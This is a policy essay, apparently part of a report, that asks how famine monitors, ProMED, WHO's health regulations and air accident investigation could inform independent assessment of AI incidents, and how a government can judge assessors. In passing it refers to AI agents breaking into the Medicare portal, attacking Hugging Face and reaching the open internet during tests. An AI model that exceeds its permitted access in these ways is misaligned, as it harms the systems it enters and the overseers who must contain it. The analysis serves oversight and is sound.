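On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET warned that if food remained cut off from northern Gaza, deaths from hunger and disease there would most likely pass the famine threshold between January and March. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called it "irresponsible to issue a report like this" (Israel Hayom, *US ambassador Lew slams agency's Gaza famine report*, 2024). According to Knickmeyer's *The US says it pushed retraction of a famine warning* (2024), FEWS NET withdrew the alert within days at the US government's request.

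Lew argued that nobody knew how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people thought to be in the area had recently fled. FEWS NET had written that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 remained. According to AP's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, USAID said it had raised discrepancies before publication and before Lew's statement, and that FEWS NET published without resolving them.

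USAID may have had a fair technical point. The review committee had already rejected one FEWS NET analysis of the same area, and population figures in a war are often unreliable. But USAID also paid for the forecasts, and the US government was Israel's main ally. USAID could have published its objections beside the alert and asked the committee to judge. A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and more food entered Gaza, so nobody can now test a forecast that assumed the blockade would continue.

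The committee confirmed famine in Gaza on 22 August 2025. NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* counts 522 days from the first evidence to that confirmation. There may not have been a famine throughout that period, since in June 2024 the committee found a risk of famine but no famine.

A month after the dispute over Gaza, the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. USAID ordered the contractor, Chemonics, to stop work on 27 January 2025, and the website went offline two days later, according to Context's *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts*. Chemonics lost the money to pay its staff, and researchers around the world lost access to the network's old data and new forecasts. The US Geological Survey put some information on a temporary site, but its programme manager said this did not replace the original. In El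 Salvador, an association of about 125,000 growers had relied on the network's bulletins to advise its members. Neither the growers nor any of the governments that used the forecasts had a say in the decision.

The interruption lasted through June 2025 and affected two of that year's three assessment rounds (World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026)). By August the network was rehiring, and it found that many of its former staff had kept working informally after losing their jobs. This helped the network restart, but a government can't count on dismissed analysts to keep working without pay.

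The IPC was still working during the shutdown, but users could not substitute its forecasts for FEWS NET's without adjustment. Some aid schemes release money automatically when a forecast reaches a certain class. In parts of Somalia, FEWS NET had put 20 to 30 per cent of projected months in class 4 or 5, while the IPC had put at most 10 per cent in those classes. A charity that switched from FEWS NET to the IPC without changing its threshold would have paid out much less often, even if hunger stayed the same. A government with two AI assessors should likewise learn how their scales compare before it needs to replace one.

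After its return, FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen in the summer of 2026. The administration had cut aid to all three countries. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) quotes Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, who suspected that the government didn't want its own system "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September. The network had also published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. Even if Konyndyk is wrong about the motive, the State Department acknowledges that policy priorities affect which countries the network covers.

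### Pressure from the government under assessment

On the day FEWS NET published its Gaza alert, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's cooperation with the IPC. The IPC was about to report that famine had spread to five areas of Sudan and could reach ten by May. In a letter, the minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that "undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity", according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). He objected that the report lacked recent data on malnutrition and the harvest, and doubted that the IPC could collect reliable evidence in areas held by the Rapid Support Forces, the army's enemy in the civil war. Sudan also complained that nobody had consulted a government team before publication, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

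Sudan's government had a reasonable complaint about gaps in the data, but it had helped to cause them. It headed the IPC's working group in the country, and Reuters had found that it obstructed the group's work earlier in 2024, delaying by months a famine finding for the Zamzam displacement camp, where people were eating leaves. Letting a government lead the analysis brings in local knowledge and makes the results easier for officials to accept, but it also lets the government delay findings it dislikes.

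The IPC still published its report on 24 December. Western countries funded the IPC and many organisations supplied its evidence, so Sudan's withdrawal weakened the analysis but did not end it. The IPC kept working on Sudan, and in November 2025 NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025* (2025) reported a further famine finding there.

Other governments have put pressure on the IPC. Ethiopia stopped working with it after a 2021 finding that 350,000 people faced catastrophic hunger. In Myanmar, the military government's representatives warned aid workers against releasing data on hunger, and the IPC removed an assessment from its website because it feared for the researchers' safety. The IPC can publish over a minister's objection from its office in Rome, but the people who weigh children for its assessments live in the country and may face retaliation.

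Such obstruction and a lack of money leave large gaps in the data. The World Bank notes that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the main annual report on food crises had no acceptable data for 2025. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, interviewed 1.1 million households in 2024 but only 800,000 in 2025. The Bank's economists point out that monitoring costs millions and informs decisions worth billions, so cutting it saves little.

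### ProMED

ProMED (the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases) is closer to a non-state assessor than FEWS NET is. Scientists started it in 1994 as a free email list, and the International Society for Infectious Diseases, a non-profit, has run it since 1999. Doctors, vets, laboratory staff and readers of local news send in reports of unusual illness. Moderators with expertise in fields such as virology or animal disease choose what to publish, comment on how plausible it is and ask readers for more information. They can publish a rumour within hours if they label it as a request for information.

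On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question from Stephen Cunnion, a retired US Navy doctor, asking whether anyone knew about an outbreak in Guangzhou. Someone had written to him about an online chat room for teachers, where a person in the city reported that hospitals had closed and people were dying. The next day China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about 305 cases of a severe respiratory disease and five deaths in the surrounding province. The disease, SARS, went on to kill nearly 800 people. ProMED's post came almost three months after the first known cases, and WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March.

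In 2012 ProMED helped investigators link patients in different countries. Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, used it to report a new coronavirus, later named MERS. British scientists trying to diagnose a patient from Qatar read the post and found that he had almost the same virus. Zaki lost his job and left Saudi Arabia, which he blamed on pressure from the health ministry.

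ProMED was quicker with COVID-19. On 30 December 2019 its deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, heard about social media posts describing a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. She and her colleagues found a Chinese news report on an urgent notice from the city's health authorities, and just before midnight in New York they published a request for information on the undiagnosed pneumonia. HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital, had flagged the outbreak minutes earlier, but with little detail and a seriousness rating of only 3 out of 5. ProMED's editors explained to readers why the news might matter.

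These are ProMED's best-known successes, and a fair assessment would also count the rumours that proved unfounded. A request for information is also easier to get right than a forecast, because it implies only that something needs checking. But ProMED's posts were useful because health authorities could check them quickly and at little cost, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms might be acceptable.

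In July 2023 the society announced that ProMED, despite its reputation, was in financial trouble. The society planned to charge for subscriptions and restrict access to the archive, partly because others were copying the data in bulk for their own products. In early August about 20 of the moderators stopped work and explained why in an open letter on ProMED. They received only small stipends, complained that payments were late, and objected that the society had announced the plan without consulting them. ProMED survived the strike, and Boston University has since started a similar service, BEACON, which combines AI with human experts and includes people who used to work on ProMED.

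ProMED did not need permission from any government, but no government was obliged to support it. The readers who benefited most, including health ministries in poor countries, were used to a free service, and charging them would have cut off some of the people who send in reports.

### Article 9

WHO can turn a report from a network such as ProMED into an official inquiry. The older rules covered only a few diseases, and WHO had to rely on states to report outbreaks in their own territory. After SARS, governments agreed on broader rules, the International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country. Article 9 lets WHO take account of reports from sources other than the state concerned, such as doctors, journalists and non-profits.

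WHO first assesses such a report using standard epidemiological methods. Before it acts, it must consult the state where the event is supposedly happening and try to get the report verified. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever public health information it has. WHO then offers to work with the state to assess the danger. If the state refuses, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough, but it can't send investigators without the state's permission.

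The rules protect the accused state from action based on an unchecked rumour, but give less protection to the person who reported it. WHO must make the information it receives available to member states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". Whether someone in Zaki's position remained anonymous would depend largely on how WHO interpreted that phrase.

WHO's software for scanning public sources picked up ProMED's Wuhan post on 31 December 2019. The same day, WHO's office in China found a statement on the Wuhan health authority's website. WHO asked China to verify the outbreak on 1 January, and on 3 January China provided information on 44 cases. The system quickly turned a public report into an official question, but what WHO learned still depended on how open China was, and China took about two days to supply details that the International Health Regulations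 ask for within one. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the regulations held back rapid action.

### What carries over to AI incidents

An assessor of AI incidents could copy many of these organisations' methods. The IPC's thresholds give officials and donors in different countries a shared definition of "famine", but "loss of control" has no agreed definition. An agreed scale for AI incidents could base its thresholds on how many systems the agent entered, whether it went against its instructions, and how long people needed to stop it. A separate panel could review any claim in the top class before the assessor published it, as the Famine Review Committee does for famine. The panel would cost much less than a second full-time assessor because it would meet only for the gravest cases,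 but members without ties to developers would be hard to find.

For less certain reports, ProMED's request for information is a better model. In June 2026, a ProMED for AI could have published what DSEwiki's moderators were seeing as they deleted the agents' posts and asked whether other sites had seen anything similar. Unlike the automated AI incident monitors, it would have had moderators with the experience to judge what the posts might be.

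Governments could also decide in advance what they will do when they receive a warning. In February 2026 Somalia activated a national preparedness plan for the first time, and the World Bank says this released $50 million from one of its crisis funds for an early response. A plan for AI incidents could cost far less. It might require the technical team to take any public portal with a named weakness offline the same day, without waiting for a minister to understand the warning.

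But AI forecasts would have to be different. A drought takes months to become a famine, so FEWS NET can track the failing rains, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in days. An outside assessor is unlikely to predict the day and target of such an attack, but could more realistically forecast the conditions for one, for example that within six months anyone will be able to download a model capable of breaking into old government software. FEWS NET also forecasts conditions, and isn't expected to identify the families who will go hungry.

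It would also take much longer to find out whether an assessor of AI incidents was any good. FEWS NET has rated hundreds of areas several times a year, so researchers can compare thousands of its forecasts with later assessments. Serious AI incidents are still few, and for many of them the developer would supply the facts used to check the assessor's findings.

AI incidents differ from famines and epidemics mainly in where the evidence is. A famine leaves malnourished children, empty markets and failed crops in the country concerned, and an epidemic leaves patients and samples. A government can hide some of this, but outsiders can still learn about it from aid workers, doctors, refugees and satellite images. The IPC could still reach a finding after Sudan withdrew. If OpenAI had refused to share its transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, outsiders would have had no such alternatives.

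For the same reason, copying Article 9 unchanged would not work for AI. WHO asks the state where the outbreak is happening. If somebody had asked Australia in July 2026 whether an AI agent had entered the Medicare portal, officials would have answered truthfully that they knew of no breach. The question would have had to go to OpenAI, which held the records. An AI version would need to put the 24-hour duty on developers, or on the states where they are based. The second option would require the cooperation of the United States, which has rejected the UN's authority over AI. A small state that requires notice of incidents in its contracts with developers could add a duty to answer such questions, and name an outside assessor as one of the parties allowed to ask.

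Famine and epidemic warnings also need protection from their funders. FEWS NET had one main funder and lost its website within two days of a stop-work order, while ProMED had no secure income. A cap on each funder's share of the funding, as proposed for the international AI monitor, would make it harder for a single funder to close an assessor. The assessor should also keep a public copy of its data in another country and enough money in reserve to finish the assessments it has started. A funder could still comment on a draft, as USAID did on the Gaza alert, if the assessor published the comments and the funder could not withdraw the text.

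## Air accident investigation carried out for another state

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access as air accident investigators. An international treaty requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate and gives it control of the evidence, so investigators don't need an invitation from the manufacturer. If that country lacks the skills, it can hand some or all of the work to others.

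### The rules in Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the technical annexes to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) covers accident investigation. The country where an accident happened must open an investigation, but it may delegate all or part of the work to another state or to a regional investigation organisation. The annex gives a lack of resources or capability as one reason to delegate. A party that takes on the whole investigation also writes the final report, but the country usually stays in charge if it delegates only one task, such as reading the flight recorders.

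The country must keep the aircraft and its contents safe, and photograph or otherwise preserve anything that might disappear. The investigator in charge controls the wreckage, the recorders and the air traffic records. Other states must supply relevant information when asked. A state with flight recorder data must hand it over and may not release it without permission. Every state must also keep its investigators independent of its aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere.

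The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents. It doesn't assign blame or liability, and it has to stay separate from any court case. Investigators may publish parts of cockpit recordings and witness statements only where they matter to the analysis, because people might stop speaking openly if their words appeared elsewhere.

Other states can take part, and their rights depend on their connection to the accident. The table shows how these rules apply to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

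| State | Its connection to the accident | What it was entitled to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | The crash happened there, and the aircraft and airline were Ethiopian | Everything, with control of the evidence and the report |
| United States | Boeing designed and built the aircraft there | The site, the wreckage, the reading of the recorders, all relevant evidence and the meetings on findings; it could bring advisers from Boeing |
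| France | It read the recorders at Ethiopia's request | The same, though Ethiopia could have limited France to matters connected with its help |
| Kenya and others | Their citizens died | The site, facts approved for release, news of progress and the final report |

For accidents that attract a lot of public attention, Annex 13 recommends a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should come out within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the investigating state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Before publishing the final report, the state sends a draft to the main participants, who have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It must then either include the substance of their comments or, if they wish, append the comments to the report. A participant therefore can't block a finding but can have its disagreement printed with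 the report. OpenAI, by contrast, had the right to remove passages from METR's report.

### Why France read the recorders

Ethiopia led the investigation into flight 302 but could not read the flight recorders. *Boeing 737 Max* (Dobush, 2019) reported that the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pushed for its own experts to analyse them. Ethiopia also considered the British and German agencies, according to *France's BEA To Analyze Recorders from Ill-fated 737 Max* (AIN, 2019). The Germans declined because the aircraft had a new type of recorder with new software. "We can't do it," their spokesperson said in *Ethiopian crash France accepts black box analysis US grounds Boeing* (Africanews, 2019). Even a rich country's investigators may lack the tools for a new model, and the same could easily happen with AI.

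France's agency, the BEA, agreed to decode the 737 Max's black boxes. Ethiopia chose Paris to ensure independence from Boeing, according to *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023, reprinted from The Seattle Times). The airline called the choice of a European agency strategic, because the American aviation regulator had been alone in arguing that the Max should keep flying (AJOT, *France to decode 737 black boxes as Macron chases Airbus orders*).

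France had its own interests in the case, since Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, has its headquarters there and a French company helps make the Max's engines. But at first Ethiopia asked the BEA only to download the data, not to analyse them. The Americans were also entitled to take part in the read-out, which would have made it hard for the French to misreport the data unnoticed. BEA (2023) explains that France then appointed a representative to the investigation, as Annex 13 allows assisting states to do. Its experts went on to study the aircraft's systems and the crew's performance.

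### What the agencies disagreed about

Ethiopia's investigators dated their *Preliminary Report* (2019) the same month as the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), is dated 23 December 2022. It took almost four times the 12 months given in Annex 13. The transport minister blamed pandemic lockdowns, according to Fana's *Ministry unveils ET 302 Boeing 737-8 Max aircraft accident investigation final report* (2022). A civil war in Ethiopia added to the delay. But safety measures did not depend on the final report. The American regulator grounded the Max three days after the crash, and the NTSB sent the regulator seven safety recommendations that September.

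The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The head of the investigation also faulted Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). The American and French agencies agreed that MCAS was a major cause, but disagreed with the report about the sensor and the crew.

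The Ethiopians thought the sensor had probably failed because of a production defect, while the other two agencies thought a bird had most likely hit it. The French relied partly on wind tunnel tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in clearing its product. But the NTSB's analysis of the flight data also pointed to an impact, and the agency noted that the Ethiopians had not searched for bird remains where the sensor failed. A bird strike therefore seems the better explanation.

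In its comments on the report, the BEA argued that the crew was in difficulty before MCAS activated. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the procedure for the warning he had received. The crew also left the engines at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was soon flying too fast. When the pilots later cut electric power to the tail to stop MCAS, they had to move it with a hand wheel, which they couldn't turn at that speed. The first officer had fewer than 400 flying hours, and the BEA complained that Ethiopia had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties. It also criticised the airline for sending Boeing's instructions on MCAS through a system that could not check whether pilots had understood them.

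Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that the public would now blame a bird or the pilots. Boeing had already accepted sole liability in a 2021 settlement. De Luis was right that an aircraft should survive the failure of one sensor. But investigators trying to prevent accidents also have to ask why the crew didn't regain control, since other airlines might be training their pilots in the same way.

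All three governments had something at stake. Ethiopia owns the airline that its report largely spared from criticism, and the NTSB belongs to Boeing's home country. France is home to Airbus, which would probably have gained more from a report that blamed only Boeing, so the French agency's support makes the NTSB's criticism more convincing.

Annex 13 entitled both agencies to have their comments appended to Ethiopia's final report. The NTSB commented on a first draft in 2021 and in more detail on a revised one (NTSB 2022), but the final report contained only a link to the older comments. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing the newer ones itself on 27 December, and the BEA followed a week later. In January the NTSB published further comments, objecting among other things to the claim that crews had lacked information about MCAS. The annex could not make Ethiopia comply, but both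 agencies had seen the evidence and could publish without Ethiopia's permission. An AI assessor would need a contract that gives it a similar right to publish.

### A shared agency in West Africa

Many states have no facilities for reading flight recorders, and some have pooled their investigators. West African ministers signed an agreement on 30 June 2009 to set up the Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency (BAGAIA), according to ICAO's *BAGs signing ceremony*. BAGAIA's *RAIO Experience and Feedback* (2024) lists the members as Cape Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The heads of their national investigation bureaus sit on its board (GhanaWeb's *New BAGAIA Board inaugurated to strengthen aviation safety in West Africa* (2025)).

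BAGAIA's commissioner, Charles Irikefe Erhueh, reported when he left office that member states had completed more than 160 investigations and issued over 340 safety recommendations. The region had gone six years without losing an aircraft, according to Nigerian Flight Deck's *Accident Investigation, regional aviation safety cooperation*. These figures cover the members' own investigations, so they don't show how much the agency contributed. Some of the practical help comes from Nigeria, the agency's largest member. The head of Nigeria's investigation bureau told a BAGAIA meeting in 2025 that the bureau had supported Liberia and Ghana (Ghana News Agency, *Aviation Safety*, 2025).

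Money has been a problem for years. Members failed to pay their dues, which held up training, equipment purchases and help for states setting up their own bureaus, according to B&FT's *Fulfil financial obligations to ensure safe airspace*. Erhueh warned that irregular funding and limited participation put the agency's gains at risk, Omoh reported in *BAGAIA Seeks Greater Support, Funding from BAG States*. In a year without a crash, a finance ministry can easily decide to put off paying its dues. A regional AI agency would face the same problem, so it might do better to collect several years' dues in advance.

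Distance is another drawback of regional bodies. According to a presentation by ENCASIA, the European network of investigation authorities, these bodies share costs and experience but may find it harder to coordinate with local authorities after an accident. Each member state would still need someone at home to secure the evidence and let the investigators in.

ICAO audits how well its member states meet its safety standards, so they can't just assume they are ready to investigate an accident. In 2025, Ghana was already assessing itself for an audit due in 2026 or 2027. No international body audits whether governments could investigate an AI incident.

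### What an AI version would need

Proposals for a software accident board predate today's AI agents. In 2016 the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, which would investigate failures much as the NTSB investigates crashes. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, also modelled on the NTSB. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. METR's proposal for root-cause investigations describes methods that an AI board could use. But a national board would give a foreign victim no rights unless states agreed to add them.

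Such an agreement would first have to require developers to preserve logs. A flight recorder runs on every flight, before anyone knows whether there will be an accident. OpenAI could not have discovered the Medicare breach if it had deleted its old records. Developers would need to keep the transcripts of agents with internet access for a fixed period, perhaps a year, in a store the agents can't alter. After an incident, they would also have to keep the test environment, the safeguard settings and the exact model involved. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the model involved in that case.

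A state harmed by an AI incident would also need to hear about it. Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happened normally notifies the other states involved. If that state doesn't know about a serious incident, the state where the aircraft is registered or the airline's home state must notify it. Current AI notification laws have no such rule for foreign victims, and an AI version of the rule would have to bind developers as well as states.

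The agreement would also have to define which incidents give a state the right to investigate. Annex 13 treats a serious incident as an event that differs from an accident only in its result. Investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how many effective defences were left. By this test, the Medicare breach would count as serious, even though the damage was small, if the agent didn't reach sensitive data only because its task didn't call for them, but not if other barriers protected those data.

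The harmed state would need the right to demand the records and to delegate the work. Annex 13 allows delegation only to another state or a regional organisation, so a non-state body like METR could not take over a crash investigation. But the investigating state can call on the best technical experts from any source, and participating states can appoint outside experts as advisers. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement. For example, Ghana could open the investigation and demand the transcripts, and a non-state assessor could read them on its behalf. The assessor would get access through Ghana's legal right, without needing the developer's invitation.

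Developers would want protection for their trade secrets. Boeing's employees can take part in a crash investigation as advisers to the American representative, and everyone involved must keep the findings confidential until the investigating state agrees to release them. AI developers could also send advisers, and show the most sensitive material, such as the model's weights, only on their own premises. They might still fear that a government would exaggerate a minor incident to see a valuable model. The government could reduce this risk by delegating the technical work to an assessor that both sides trust.

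If a developer objected to publishing a particular secret, someone else would have to decide whether to publish it. The investigating state shouldn't decide alone, because Ethiopia's report showed that an investigating state may cut embarrassing passages. Giving every participant an express right to publish its disagreement would help with both problems.

The rule that air accident investigations don't assign blame would be harder to copy. Australia plans to penalise developers that fail to disclose incidents, and California is suing OpenAI. Engineers would speak more freely if courts could not easily obtain their interviews, but legislators would have to accept that some useful evidence would stay out of court.

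### Incidents without a wreck

One objection to the aviation comparison is that a crash usually leaves a wreck in one country, but an AI agent doesn't. Ethiopia could turn down the NTSB because it had the flight recorders and could choose who read them. Australia could not choose who examined most of the evidence after the Medicare breach, because OpenAI held it.

Annex 13 already covers some cases where evidence is outside the investigating state's territory. If an aircraft has a serious incident over one country and lands in another, the state of registry or of the airline must supply the recorder data to the investigating state on request. For an accident at sea outside any state's territory, the state of registry leads the investigation. From 26 November 2026 the annex also covers certain remotely piloted aircraft. Evidence about these includes the pilot's control station, which may be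 far from the crash, and its data link to the aircraft. Investigators can therefore work with scattered evidence as long as some state has a duty to hand it over. Logs are also easier to share than a wreck because several states can study copies at once.

Deciding which states should be responsible is harder for AI incidents than for air accidents. Aircraft carry marks that show where they are registered, but no public register links an AI agent to a country, and anybody can run a model that is free to download. One developer's agents may also enter systems in dozens of countries within a few weeks. If every affected state opened its own investigation, the developer would face many overlapping demands and might answer the states with the biggest markets first. Instead, the state with the most serious harm could lead and the others take part, or the states could jointly delegate the work to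 one body.

The United States would also have to agree, because much of the evidence is there. It accepts foreign-led investigations in aviation partly because it benefits from the same rules. Americans fly on foreign airlines, and Boeing aircraft sometimes crash in other countries, where the NTSB needs to see the wreckage. In AI, the United States currently has much more evidence to give than to receive. That could change if an AI agent from a Chinese developer broke into an American hospital or power company, because American investigators would need records held in China.

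## How a government can test an assessor

A government with a legal right to a developer's records would still have to choose who reads them. Officials who cannot follow an analysis of transcripts must decide whether to believe the people who wrote it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice with no opinion of his own on the subject can reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A ministry choosing an AI assessor can use all five, but none is reliable by itself.

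### The arguments

An expert's argument usually mixes statements that a novice can check with others that he can't. Goldman calls the first kind exoteric and the second esoteric. A novice can't judge whether a passage of an agent's reasoning reveals an intention to deceive, but he can check whether the assessor read all the transcripts or only those the developer had picked. In the dispute over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, an official didn't need to know aerodynamics to ask whether anyone had looked for bird remains.

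A novice can also watch how experts deal with objections. If one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge any single answer. METR (2026) gave officials a chance to try this when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. A reader with no training in machine learning could list METR's objections and look for Anthropic's answer to each.

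Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is a practised debater. A large developer can afford better writers than a small non-profit, and an honest assessor who admits to gaps may sound less convincing than a confident one.

### Illustration 1: false alarms and second opinions

A ministry that doubts one assessor may ask another. How much it learns if they agree depends on how often each is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. The numbers in these examples are invented to show the arithmetic.

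Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 reports of possible AI incidents in a year, and 50 are real. It flags 40 of the real ones (80 per cent) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10 per cent). Only 40 of its 135 alerts, or about 30 per cent, are about real incidents. This share is low because false reports far outnumber real ones, as they did among the posts that the Loss of Control Observatory screened, and not because the monitor is especially careless. If only five of the 1,000 reports were real and the monitor flagged reports at the same rates, about 4 per cent of its alerts would be about real incidents.

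Now suppose a second assessor with the same error rates examines the same reports.

| What the ministry waits for | Real incidents flagged, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert from the first assessor | 40 | 95 | 30 per cent |
| Agreement, if the two make their errors independently | 32 | about 10 | 77 per cent |
| Agreement, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 32 | about 48 | 40 per cent |
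| Agreement, if the second copies the first | 40 | 95 | 30 per cent |

Goldman's proof uses the odds that an alert is real. Before any alert, the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The first assessor flags 80 per cent of real incidents and 10 per cent of false ones, so its alert multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 19, a probability of 30 per cent. An independent second alert multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64 to 19, or 77 per cent. But if the second assessor is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, its agreement leaves the odds unchanged, even if it agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

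Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could sometimes be informative. If an experienced assessor adopts METR's findings because METR has been right before, that is some evidence that METR is good. A ministry would still be wrong to count the assessor's agreement as a second investigation.

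The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack did not independently confirm METR's report, because the panel had relied on METR. Hugging Face's own reconstruction was better confirmation because its evidence came from different machines. A second team that critically reread the same transcripts might also catch a mistake in the first team's reading, but it could not discover what was in a transcript that OpenAI had never supplied.

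Waiting for agreement also means missing more real incidents. Two independent assessors who must both raise an alert will miss 18 of the 50, whereas one alone misses 10. If the ministry acts when either of them raises an alert, it misses only two but has to deal with about 180 false alarms. It could sensibly take easy steps, such as checking a server, after one alert, and wait for independent agreement before it accuses another state.

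### Appraisals by other experts

A novice can take a degree or licence as a sign that established experts think its holder has mastered their field. AI assessors have few such credentials. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

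Under a law that California passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Applicants have until 2028 to qualify. From that year, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by competent outside auditors who are financially independent of them. A foreign ministry could consult California's list for free. But California's law is mainly about testing models, so a place on the list wouldn't prove that an organisation can investigate an incident.

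The people best able to appraise an assessor may also be too close to it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share social circles, and often a view of which risks matter, with the staff of the companies they examine. A developer's invitation to an assessor is also a kind of reference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review two of the company's incidents, which showed that Anthropic considered METR competent, but also that Anthropic could choose who would judge it.

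An assessor may list well-known projects in which it played a limited part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten institutes in the international network's joint tests. The institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, prepared test data in Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran a model. The missing record doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and access to models had partial independence at most. A ministry should ask which part of a past investigation the assessor carried out, and whether it could do that part again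 without its partners.

Adan and colleagues also draw on AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It requires that evaluators have at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. An official can check the assessor's contract for most of this without knowing how a language model works.

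### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole gap, for example if companies mostly paid for research on their most promising drugs. A novice can't tell how much of it bias explains. If he has no other reason to prefer one expert, he is justified in trusting the one without an apparent bias.

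Money is fairly easy to trace, but an AI assessor may need access more than fees. METR needs further invitations from developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same pressure on assessors in general. Some feel it less than others. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A ministry could ask any assessor what work it could still do if every developer stopped inviting it.

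Assessors sometimes have their own conduct to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet all happened in tests that one outside partner had built. If a government hired that partner to explain the incidents, the partner would be judging its own work. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may also still own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule against assessing a company in which the assessor or their immediate family holds equity.

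A bias that a whole field shares is the hardest for a novice to find. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to attract funding. AI safety organisations raise much of their money from people who worry about AI, so a frightening finding may help them more than a dull one. Consultants who hope to work for developers have the opposite incentive. A ministry could ask someone outside the field, such as a statistician or an air accident investigator, to read the reasoning and mark where the conclusion goes further than the evidence.

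### Illustration 2: twenty scored judgements

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. People who don't understand a subject can still score some answers in it, because many statements that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see it. Similarly, an official may not know whether a statistics portal has the kind of flaw that let an agent into the Medicare portal, but she can see whether penetration testers get in.

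Suppose a ministry scores 20 of an assessor's judgements and requires at least 17 to be correct. If the cases are independent and equally hard, an assessor who is right 90 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of passing, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 1 in 800 chance.

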